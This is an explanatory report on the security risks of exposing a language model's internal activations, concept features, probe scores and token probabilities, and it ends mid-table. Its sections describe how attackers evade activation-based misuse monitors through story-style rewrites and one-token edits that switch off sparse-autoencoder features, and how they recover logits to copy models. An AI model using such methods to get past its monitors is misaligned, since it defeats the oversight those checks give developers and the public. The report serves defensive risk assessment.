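# Security risks of exposing a language model's internal representations and risk signals

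## What internal activations, concept features and probes are

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results, long lists of numbers, are its internal representations. Researchers can use some of these to estimate which subjects a text touches on, whether a request is harmful, or whether the coming answer is likely to be false. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes research used to develop monitors of this kind that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model.

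These readings also create two security risks. If a developer shows them to customers, outside researchers or the public, an attacker can use them as feedback while trying to get past a safeguard. An attacker also has a reason to falsify the readings if the developer relies on them for protection. Judging either risk takes some knowledge of what the readings are and how people interpret them.

### One sentence inside a transformer

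Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same kind. Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose weights Meta has published, has 32 layers. Software first splits the model's prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prompt "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", each word is one token, so there are seven, not counting a marker that begins every text. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In this model, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

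Every layer then adds two corrections to every vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from the current and earlier positions in the text. The other comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution

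where hₗ is the vector at one position after layer l. This vector is an activation, or hidden state. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, a view that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities. For the train prompt, the probabilities at "around" amount to a guess at the hour.

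A seven-word prompt of seven tokens produces 224 activations in a 32-layer model, or about 917,000 numbers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions, so anyone who can see all of it can see everything that passes between them. Attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Wednesday" can carry traces of "The train leaves on" but not of "at around". The vector at "around", the last token, can carry traces of the entire prompt, so a developer who publishes only that activation may be publishing information about all seven words.

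### Concepts as directions

The individual numbers in an activation seldom mean anything by themselves. Most research in this area adopts the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, called a concept feature, and an activation that extends further along that direction contains more of the concept. Researchers usually measure how far an activation extends along a direction with the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

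The idea grew out of word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, show how much such findings depend on the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of analogy questions on an early benchmark and fewer than 30% on a larger one. The survey also describes a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Researchers tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, and succeeded 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead tried to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The activations did represent the board linearly, but by player rather than by color. A failed attempt to read something from activations is therefore weak evidence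 that they do not contain it, which makes it harder to certify them as harmless.

Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, while the weak version is nearly impossible to refute. A result for one feature is also weak evidence about another. In two models, for example, researchers found a linear representation of the relation between a country and its capital, but not of the relation between a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues advise treating every claim of this type as a claim about one model, one layer, one definition of the concept and one dataset, which is sensible for security assessments too.

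In the best-known counterexample, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week and the months each lie in order on a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). A circle needs two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together, and the weekday circle came close to meeting that definition. They found few other interpretable examples and say they cannot tell whether such features are rare or their search method is weak. For most practical purposes, a single direction is still a good first approximation, but it may capture only part of a concept.

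### Sparse autoencoders

Somebody who does not know in advance which directions to look for can let a second, smaller network find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, state the approximation in its standard form:

x ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ + b

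Here x is the activation, each d is a direction from the dictionary, each f(x) is a strength of zero or more, and b is a fixed offset, the bias. An encoder computes the strengths: it multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias of its own, and applies a function that sets most results to zero. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + … + fₘ(x))

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction. The sum of strengths penalises the use of many features at once, and the number λ sets the balance between them. With a higher λ the SAE uses fewer features and rebuilds the activation less exactly.

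The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers. In one of the models that Suresh and colleagues studied, an activation had 768 numbers and the dictionary had 49,152 entries. This makes sense only if a model represents far more concepts in its activations than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Superposition works as long as a given text involves only a few of the concepts. Each SAE covers a single layer, so a twelve-layer model needs twelve SAEs.

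SAE training uses no labels. After training, a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The name is an interpretation and can be wrong or too narrow. Researchers have separately studied how easily small changes to the input disturb SAE features.

### Probes, and one score worked out by hand

A probe starts from the other end. Its maker already has a question, for example whether a request is harmful, and a set of texts with the answers attached. Training finds the weights w and bias b that best separate the two groups. A linear probe then computes

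score = w·x + b

and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) mentions a harmless use of the same formula, estimating the probability that a model's output will be in French.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Let the direction for "this text is about computer security" be (2, 1) and the direction for "the writer wants to attack something" be (1, 1). A question about a famous data breach has strength 3 on security and 0 on attack, so its activation is 3·(2, 1) = (6, 3). A request for help with a break-in has strength 2 on both, so its activation is 2·(2, 1) + 2·(1, 1) = (6, 4). Suppose also that a probe has weights (−1, 2), bias −1 and threshold 0.

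| Text | Activation | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a past breach | (6, 3) | −1·6 + 2·3 − 1 = −1 | no |
| Request for help with a break-in | (6, 4) | −1·6 + 2·4 − 1 = +1 | yes |

The weights differ from the attack direction, (1, 1). Using (1, 1) as the weights would give the two texts almost the same score before any bias, 9 and 10, because the security topic also contributes to the score. The weights (−1, 2) remove that contribution because their dot product with the security direction, (2, 1), is zero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the distinction between weights and direction precise. The model stores a feature along a representation vector, and a probe vector, which may be different, recovers it. To measure a feature with little interference from the others, the probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to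 their representation vectors.

Their main theorem shows that recovering features by dot product alone takes more dimensions. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover all the features. Linear probes, which use only dot products, need at least about k²·log(m/k)/log k. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed with unrestricted decoding and nearly quadruples them with linear probes. The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee for idealised vectors and is not based on measurements of an actual model. Still, it gives a reason to expect more interference on texts that mix many subjects.

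Real texts have many tokens, each with its own activation. The simplest probe scores each activation and averages the scores, but inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens need other designs. Probes are attractive for monitoring because they require only a small calculation on activations the model has to compute anyway. An activation monitor is one or more probes used this way on a deployed model.

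### False alarms and misses

A probe's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Lowering the probe's threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, so neither rate is informative without the other.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected for further work missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.71% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a past breach happened. The false positive rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless prompts are in the test, and a vendor who tests only on ordinary conversation will report a misleadingly low rate.

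Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than caught attacks. If 100 of 100,000 short requests were attacks (an invented proportion), the probe would catch about 91 of them and miss 9 at the rates above. It would also flag about 700 of the 99,900 harmless requests, nearly eight false alarms for every attack caught. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted the error rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks when they chose their threshold.

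### Steering: does the feature do anything?

A probe can score well by detecting a signal that merely accompanies the behaviour of interest. The standard check is steering, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation while the model is running, or removes the feature's contribution, and observes whether the output changes. In a famous case, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its strength shifted the model's answers towards the bridge.

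Engels and colleagues ran a test of this type on the weekday circle. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. In the activation at the day's token, they set the position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced everything else with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so both models use the circle to compute the answer. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have the geometry without being able to use it, at least on that task.

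A follow-up shows that a readable signal can be misleading. Engels and colleagues had noticed that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. They were systematic but small, at most 6.3 degrees when neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. In steering tests on prompts like the one about the train, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early prompts, changed it by one to two hours. The model does encode the time of day, but almost entirely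 outside the circle, so a probe on the circle would have picked up a by-product.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. This doesn't undermine the finding that models compute with the weekday positions, but it casts doubt on whether the points between them mean anything. Steering results also depend on the layer. Pushing along the same ring changed the output in steps at layer 2 but smoothly at layer 28, close to the output. An assessor should ask which layer an experimenter steered, how large the push was, and whether a random push of equal size had the same effect.

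Features that are easy to label do not always steer the model reliably. Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations an image model produced when given only random noise, and many of the resulting features still had a coherent visual theme. They counted a feature as steerable only if adding its direction changed the model's label for all 32 neutral images, and only some of the coherent features passed this test.

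### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a model or a monitor get it wrong. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial examples for attacks on an internal reading. The attacker searches all texts within a fixed number of token insertions, deletions or replacements of the original for the one whose reading differs most from the original reading. An attacker may also aim for a particular false reading, such as that of an innocent text.

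In the two-number example, the break-in request sat at (6, 4) and scored +1. Moving the activation to (6.3, 3.5), a change of only about 8% of its length, would lower the score to −6.3 + 7 − 1 = −0.3, and the probe would miss the request. Attackers cannot normally set activations directly, but they can edit text. It is an open question whether they can find an edit that brings the score below the threshold while the model still gives the harmful answer. If the probe measures a by-product that the model does not use to produce its answer, an attacker may be able to change the score without changing the model's behaviour.

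Testing how well a probe reads a signal therefore does not show whether it can withstand someone who wants to change that signal. Such a test measures the probe's average error on collected texts, but withstanding an attacker requires a low error on the worst text the attacker can produce. Ordinary training reduces the average error and does not guarantee a low error on that worst text.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.58% of plain short attacks. It missed 2.41% of the prompts they built by applying published jailbreaks (known tricks for getting round a model's refusals) to the same sort of request. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as part of a story, the miss rate rose to 42.46%. An automated check confirmed that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful responses.

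The researchers call this last test "adaptive red teaming", which is a slight overstatement. An adaptive attacker changes inputs in response to the defence, but these prompts came from a single rewrite without feedback. An earlier version let an attacking model try repeatedly and learn whether it had succeeded, but this did not work significantly better. Neither version tested how far a patient human with access to the probe's scores would get.

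## Listing which internal signals are exposed, and to whom

A security assessment of internal signals starts by listing each signal and recording who can see it, how precisely, and how often. Precision and frequency matter because an attacker gains much more from a risk score shown to three decimal places after every request than from the same score rounded to "high" or "low" in a monthly report.

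### Token probabilities

Some services show customers the probability of the chosen token and of a few alternatives, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"). *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced this feature for Gemini on Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, in July 2025.

Google has since withdrawn logprobs from newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer reported requesting five alternatives per token until one day the service began returning an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault, and a reply said it was intended for all 3.X models. The reply gave no reason, so it is not evidence that Google removed logprobs for security.

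OpenAI has also restricted access to token probabilities. According to its *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for them whenever the model's reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always run with reasoning on, so their customers get no probabilities, but the cheaper GPT-6 Luna can run with it off. User reports on older models vary. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1 but a server error from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when asking for two or more. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4. An assessor should therefore send test requests and date the results, because the documentation may not match what the service returns at the time.

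The inventory also has to cover settings that customers control. Many services accept a logit bias, a number that the customer adds to a token's logit (its score before conversion into a probability) to make that token more or less likely. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) shows that this setting can be enough to recover probabilities for the whole vocabulary from a service that returns only sampled text or the five most likely tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reconstructs all the logits from a few visible probabilities and the bias setting, and uses them to copy part of a commercial model. At the time, OpenAI already limited customers to biasing at most 300 tokens, each by no more than 100 in either direction.

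Even when a service returns only the chosen token, earlier methods can recover the differences between logits. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can also reveal the actual values. Under their assumptions, an attacker needs at most 52 queries to recover two withheld logits exactly. They succeeded on all 128 test inputs to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in each of three programs that companies use to run language models. The assumptions are fairly strict. The attacker must know the range in which the logits lie, the service must always choose the highest-scoring token, and the same input must produce the same logits every time. Chen and Gong propose subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the customer's bias. This hid the actual values in their controlled tests, but the earlier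 methods can still recover the differences.

### Alarms, delays and risk scores

Anyone who can send a request can see a refusal, a yes-or-no signal that often comes with other information. In its notes on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes classifiers that check for cyber and biological misuse while the model is writing and can block the output or pause it for several seconds. If pauses are more common on suspicious requests, a user who times the responses can learn something about the classifier even when the full answer arrives. GPT-6 Astra also has a monitor for misaligned behaviour that runs without delaying the answer, which should leave no pause to measure.

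OpenAI hides the text of its models' reasoning from customers but reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each request, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The response can also indicate that OpenAI's content filter interrupted an answer. These fields belong in the inventory even though they help customers check their bills and fix their software.

A risk score triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold, and users don't need to see it. A developer might still display it, for instance beside each answer to warn of possible errors. Every user could then see, after each request, how far the score was from the threshold.

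### Dashboards, steering and stored activations

A feature dashboard is a page that shows which concept features are active in a text and how strongly. It may be open to the public or only to a few invited researchers. A steering interface also lets an attacker test what a feature does instead of guessing from its label.

Stored activations are easy to overlook because customers never see them. Developers may keep them to train probes or investigate faults, which exposes them to employees, contractors, and anyone who breaks into the storage. A single activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, but how much of the prompt someone could recover from it must be measured separately. Someone with a copy can also study it indefinitely without sending the service more requests, so limits on requests give no protection.

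A published SAE is useful only to someone who also has the model's activations, which usually means that the weights are public. Li and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, so they could calculate the concept readings for any altered text at full precision, as often as they liked. The developer's monitoring team would not have seen any of these calculations.

### Access levels and open weights

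People usually sort viewers into three access levels. With black-box access they see only text output, with grey-box access they also see probabilities or scores, and with white-box access they see weights and activations as well. Sources draw the lines differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts observing activations under grey-box access, along with fine-tuning the model on one's own data, and reserves white-box access for viewers who can also change the model's internal states. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts access to full activations as white-box. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by what they know, so its white-box attacker also knows the training data. A developer who promises an outside laboratory "grey-box access" could therefore mean a handful of probabilities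 or the activations themselves, so it is safer to name the signals.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside assessors' current grey-box and white-box access to leading companies' models as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. The inventory should also record how long access lasts. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by such evaluators unlikely, but warn that someone allowed to test a safety classifier directly would learn its weaknesses.

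Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access that the developer cannot revoke. *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang, 2026) points out that anyone with a downloaded model can extract its activations and train probes before contacting a deployed service. Even if the developer keeps its own probe secret, others can train probes for the same property.

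Yocam and colleagues compared the probes that an attacker and a defender might train to detect hallucination. In each of four open models, they trained one probe for each side on separate data, then listed the 50 entries in the activation to which each probe gave the largest positive weights. The two lists shared only 14–36% of their entries, depending on the model. This low overlap gives less protection than it suggests, because entries in an activation can be strongly correlated, so two probes with different weights may still give similar scores. Comparing the two probes' scores on the same texts would help a developer judge how much protection secrecy provides.

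### What the attacker wants

NIST sorts attacks on predictive models by whether they make a service unavailable, make it produce wrong results, or reveal private information, including information about the model. For internal signals, separating five goals is useful because each needs its own measure of success.

- Cause a false answer. The attacker succeeds if the model says something untrue that it would not otherwise have said.
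- Make a false answer look safe. Here the answer has to remain false while its risk score falls. Hiding a harmful request from a misuse monitor is a similar problem.
- Trigger false alarms, so that the service is withheld from legitimate users.
- Recover private text, such as another customer's prompt or a record in the training data.
- Copy the model, or part of it, without paying to develop it.

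A signal's usefulness to an attacker depends on the attacker's goal and on whether the attacker can see the signal for the request being attacked. A hallucination-risk score clearly helps someone trying to make false answers look safe, but is probably of little use to someone trying to copy the weights. An attacker who hides text in a document for another person's model to read will not normally see that person's risk score. The attacker can only practise on a separate account and hope that the result carries over, and a fair test should impose the same restriction.

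False alarms tend to get less attention than missed attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially where defensive and offensive security look alike. Someone who learns which harmless wording triggers these safeguards could plant it in documents that a security team wants its model to read.

### Added risk from exposure

Once the inventory has matched signals with goals, the assessor needs to know how much difference each signal makes. The appropriate measure is

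added risk from exposure = attack success with the signal − attack success without it, at the same cost

Suppose attackers who see only text output get a false answer past a monitor in 20% of attempts, and attackers who also see the risk score succeed in 35% with the same number of queries and the same computing power. Both numbers are invented. In this example, showing the score raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, or 150 more successes per 1,000 attempts.

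If another attack succeeded in 60% of attempts both with and without the score, the monitor would have a serious problem, but hiding the score would not fix it, so the attack would not be a reason to withhold the score. A report that gave only the success rate with the score would not show this.

Attackers with and without the score both need to use the best attack available to them. If those without it use a weak method, the score will seem more dangerous than it is. Both groups also need enough attempts to give a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval around the hypothetical 15-point difference would run from about 3 to 27 points with 100 attempts per group, and from about 11 to 19 with 1,000.

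Added risk also depends on how many queries an attacker can make. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) tested three kinds of attack on seven models: extracting hidden instructions, getting round refusals, and recovering text that a model had been made to forget. Attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answer, about 100 with logits, and a few dozen with the model's visible reasoning. If a service blocked accounts after 200 queries, showing the logits could therefore turn likely failure into likely success. If it allowed 2,000, attackers would probably succeed with or without logits, so showing them would add almost no risk, even though the attack would take a tenth as many queries. An assessor should report added risk at several query limits, including the service's own.

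These savings appeared only when the attackers adjusted their queries based on what they saw. Showing the logits made no difference when Kaneko and Baldwin used simple rewording, which doesn't use them. A test with only attackers that ignore the logits will always measure an added risk of about zero.

The result also depends on what is already public. If a model has open weights and a published SAE, a dashboard showing the same features adds little beyond convenience, but for a closed model that dashboard could be an attacker's only view of its internals.

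### How much one query can reveal

A full attack test takes a lot of work, so a quick estimate of how much each signal could reveal helps decide which ones to test. By information theory, a signal with L distinguishable values carries at most log₂ L bits per query. That limit is about 10 bits for a risk score with 1,000 levels and 1 bit for a yes-or-no flag. To single out one possibility among a million, an attacker needs at least 20 queries that return the flag, but might need only two that return the score.

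A precise score also lets an attacker see partial progress. In the two-number example, the break-in request scored +1 and the alarm threshold was 0. If an edit lowers the score to 0.9, an attacker who can see the score knows the edit helped and will keep it. An attacker who sees only the flag gets an alarm both before and after the edit, so they cannot tell whether it helped. Rounding the score to ten levels would hide many of these small steps and reduce the limit to about 3.3 bits.

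A flag often reveals less than its limit of 1 bit per request. If it is raised on 1% of requests, it reveals about 0.08 bits per request on average. But attackers choose their own requests, and they can push the average towards 1 bit by staying close to the threshold.

The limit also counts bits whether or not they are useful. An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 1,660 bits, far more than any risk score, but most of those bits contain no information about how to get past a safeguard. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated that showing logits or reasoning added only about half a bit of relevant information per query, yet this accompanied the large savings described above, so a limit of 1 bit does not guarantee safety.

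An attacker can also accumulate bits over many queries. After choosing the two tokens, Chen and Gong's attacker needs at most 50 two-way answers, or 50 bits, to recover both logits. The limit for a flag also doesn't cover other signals the service reports. For example, a reasoning-token count with 10,000 possible values could carry another 13 bits, more than the 1,000-level score. A per-query limit means little for stored activations and open weights, since the attacker no longer has to query the service.

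Kaneko and Baldwin also give a formula for the smallest number of queries that any attack needs, but it fails in a simple case. If a flag is always right, one query is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, whereas the formula gives a minimum of almost seven for 99% certainty. Their measured query counts are a better guide, and a developer can repeat the measurement on its own service, one signal at a time.

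| Signal | Who may see it | Attacker's goal it may serve | Test that would settle the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Customers of some hosted models | Cause a false answer; copy the model | Compare attack success, and the accuracy of any copied part, with and without probabilities |
| Risk scores | Staff; customers if the developer displays them | Make a false answer look safe | Count false answers that get below the threshold when attackers see the score, a rounded score or only a flag |
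| Alarms, refusals and delays | Anyone who can send a request | Trigger false alarms; make a false answer look safe | Repeat the attack with uniform refusals and delays |
| Feature dashboards | Invited researchers or the public | Make a false answer look safe | Compare attackers who have the dashboard with attackers who see only text |
| Steering interfaces | Usually a few researchers | Cause a false answer | Check whether inputs found with steering work more often on the ordinary, unsteered service |
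| Stored activations | Staff, contractors, intruders | Recover private text | Compare text recovered from activations with guesses made without them |
| Published SAEs | Anyone | Make a false answer look safe | Compare attackers using the published SAE with attackers who train their own at equal cost |
| Open weights | Anyone, permanently | All five; copying needs no attack | Before release, compare attacks on the hosted service with and without the weights |

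## Testing whether small input changes can alter concept features

A concept feature can activate on text that does not contain its concept, or fail to activate on text that does. Anyone who relies on features for monitoring, or shows them on a dashboard, needs to know how often ordinary rewording causes these errors and how easily an attacker can cause them deliberately.

### Overlapping directions

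In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Text that contains one concept also produces readings for any others with overlapping directions, an effect researchers call interference.

Suppose three concepts share a two-dimensional space. Concept A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0.6, 0.8) and C has (0.6, −0.8). If a text contains B and C, each at strength 1, its activation is (0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, 0). The reading along A's direction is 1.2, although A is absent. This is higher than the reading of 1 for a text that contains only A at strength 1.

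| Concepts in the text | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for A after subtracting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.3 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| B and C | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.5 |

A trained SAE's encoder can partly correct for this through its bias. Subtracting 0.7 and setting negative results to zero, as in the last column, removes the false reading that B causes alone and keeps the true one. It doesn't remove the false reading that B and C cause together, and subtracting enough to do so would also remove the true reading from A.

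The encoder can also use weights that differ from A's direction. With weights (1, −0.75), B adds nothing to the reading for A, but C alone adds 1.2. No weights can detect A while ignoring both B and C, because B and C add up to the activation that A would produce at strength 1.2. The sparsity penalty also favours the wrong answer, since it is 1.2 for A alone and 2 for B and C together. With thousands of dimensions, the encoder can avoid such coincidences more easily. Some newer SAE designs also detect whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength, which helps them filter out interference.

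Interference between concepts can also cause false readings inside the language model. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), models can learn negative biases that suppress small false readings, but only while the total interference stays within bounds. Training adjusts these biases to combinations of concepts that are common in the training data, so an attacker can look for uncommon combinations that the biases may not correct.

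### How much overlap matters in practice

Most of the direct evidence comes from very small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. This is a correlation, and an attacker also has more features to exploit when a network represents more of them. The researchers were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extended the experiments to transformer-based image models and concluded that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but did not show that it is necessary.

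A small experiment in Wilkinson and Anley's *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition* comes closest to the example above. They trained a two-branch classifier of handwritten digits, in which one branch compressed nearly 40 active features into two dimensions. In that space, the features for 5 lay between those for 0 and 3. When they drew a figure by hand that combined a 3 with a 0, the compressed branch firmly classified it as a 5, while the other branch leaned towards 3. The two branches were almost equally accurate on ordinary digits, at 94.34% and 95.81%, so a standard accuracy test would hardly have revealed the weakness.

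Wilkinson and Anley also measured how much feature directions overlap in Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In an SAE with about 65,000 features, they compared directions using the dot product, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.49 between a feature and its closest neighbour, and 0.25 between a feature and its 27th closest. They infer that any four of a feature's 27 closest neighbours, all active at full strength, would produce a reading at least as high as the concept itself.

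That inference omits the encoder's corrections. It also assumes that all overlap is accidental, when much of it probably isn't. If 65,000 directions were placed at random in a few thousand dimensions, the closest neighbour would have a dot product of only about 0.1. The much higher figure suggests that many neighbours have related meanings, a possibility Wilkinson and Anley acknowledge. An attacker who can trigger a false reading for one chemical only by mentioning four similar chemicals gains little. Wilkinson and Anley also did not attempt the attack on a language model, where attention would first have to bring the interfering concepts together at one position.

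### Predicting mistakes from internal associations

Before anyone attacked SAEs, researchers had tried to predict a network's mistakes from the associations it had learned. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) studied ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They generated image patches that made it mistake bees for flies and noticed that the patches contained coloured circles. They guessed that the classifier labelled bees with coloured balls as flies, so a photograph of a traffic light would have the same effect. In one case, pasting a traffic light into a picture changed the classifier's output from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

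This prediction about natural images came true. But for each pasted object, the published examples are the six images out of 50 on which it worked best, and for most of the attacks the researchers tried up to ten objects. Casper and colleagues call the evaluation a proof of concept. They report no success rate that an assessor could compare with that of uninformed guesses.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo worked in the other direction in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), from a language model's mistakes to the mechanism behind them. They gave GPT-2 Small three words and the first two letters of their acronym, such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", and checked whether it predicted the third letter. Three of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, had most of the influence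 on this task. Such a subset of a model is called a circuit.

García-Carrasco and colleagues then collected 1,000 acronyms that the model got wrong. Third words beginning with A or S were heavily over-represented among them. The researchers traced the errors through the circuit and found that one head contributed most, because it pushed the prediction towards Q. They identified the weak letters from the failing examples and used the circuit to explain them, so the study is good evidence that internal access helps with diagnosis, but weaker evidence that it helps someone find weak inputs.

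Knowledge of safety-related directions has also helped researchers, among them Arditi and colleagues (2024), to study failures of refusal in open models.

### Changing one token to change an SAE reading

Li and colleagues tested SAE features directly. They used two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama3-8B, with SAEs of about 16,000 to 131,000 features. Each test paired a text with an unrelated one:

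- harmful instructions with harmless questions (a dataset called AdvBench)
- business headlines with sports headlines (AG News)
- positive with negative remarks from film reviews (SST2)
- sentences about the arts with sentences about science and technology, which the researchers had generated.

The texts were typically 5 to 30 tokens long. The researchers added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and took the reading at the end of that phrase, where the model has to summarize the text.

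The attacker could only replace one token or add one at the end. For a text of n tokens, Li and colleagues attacked each position separately, ran one more attack with an added token, and averaged the n + 1 results. A real attacker would try every position and keep the best result, so the averages probably understate how effective a one-token attack can be. The researchers ran everything on a single graphics processor and expect more computing power to make the attacks stronger.

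To compare two readings, they listed the k most active features for each text and calculated

overlap = number of features on both lists / k

where k is the number of features active in the unrelated text. If k is 100 and the lists have 29 features in common, the overlap is 29%. The attacker had one of four aims.

| Aim | How the researchers measured success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the whole reading as different as possible from the original | Overlap with the original text, which starts at 100% | Fell to roughly 20–30% |
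| Make the whole reading resemble that of the unrelated text | Overlap with the unrelated text, which starts below 30% | Nearly doubled |
| Switch off one of the text's most active features, or switch on one of its least active | Whether the feature changed state | Switching off usually worked; switching on consistently failed |
| Switch one feature to the state it has in the unrelated text | Whether the feature changed state | Usually worked |

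The attacks altered over 60% of the individually targeted features overall, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. These results are for one SAE with about 131,000 features, at layer 30 of the larger Gemma model, on the harmful instructions. Li and colleagues report similar trends for the other models and datasets.

After a change of one token, a text's overlap with its original fell to 20–30%, about as low as its overlap with a text on a different subject. The researchers had selected pairs of unrelated texts with an overlap below 30% (35% for the smaller Gemma).

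Switching a feature off seems to be easier than switching one on. This matters for a monitor because an attacker who wants to hide a harmful request needs to keep the feature that would flag it switched off. The features that Li and colleagues could not switch on were the least active ones, and they think most of these were probably "dead", meaning that no input activates them. They also switched off features with clear labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, in the sentences that normally activate those features most. They give two examples but no success rate. Labelled features that a monitor might use, including those linked to hallucination, would need the same test.

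### Is the model or the SAE at fault?

A changed reading could mean that the model itself represented the text's meaning differently. To check, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on raw activations for each model and dataset. Each probe detected a broad property of the text, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a headline was about business. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. The researchers then ran each probe on 600 altered texts and counted the additional misses.

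| Property the probe detected | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B |
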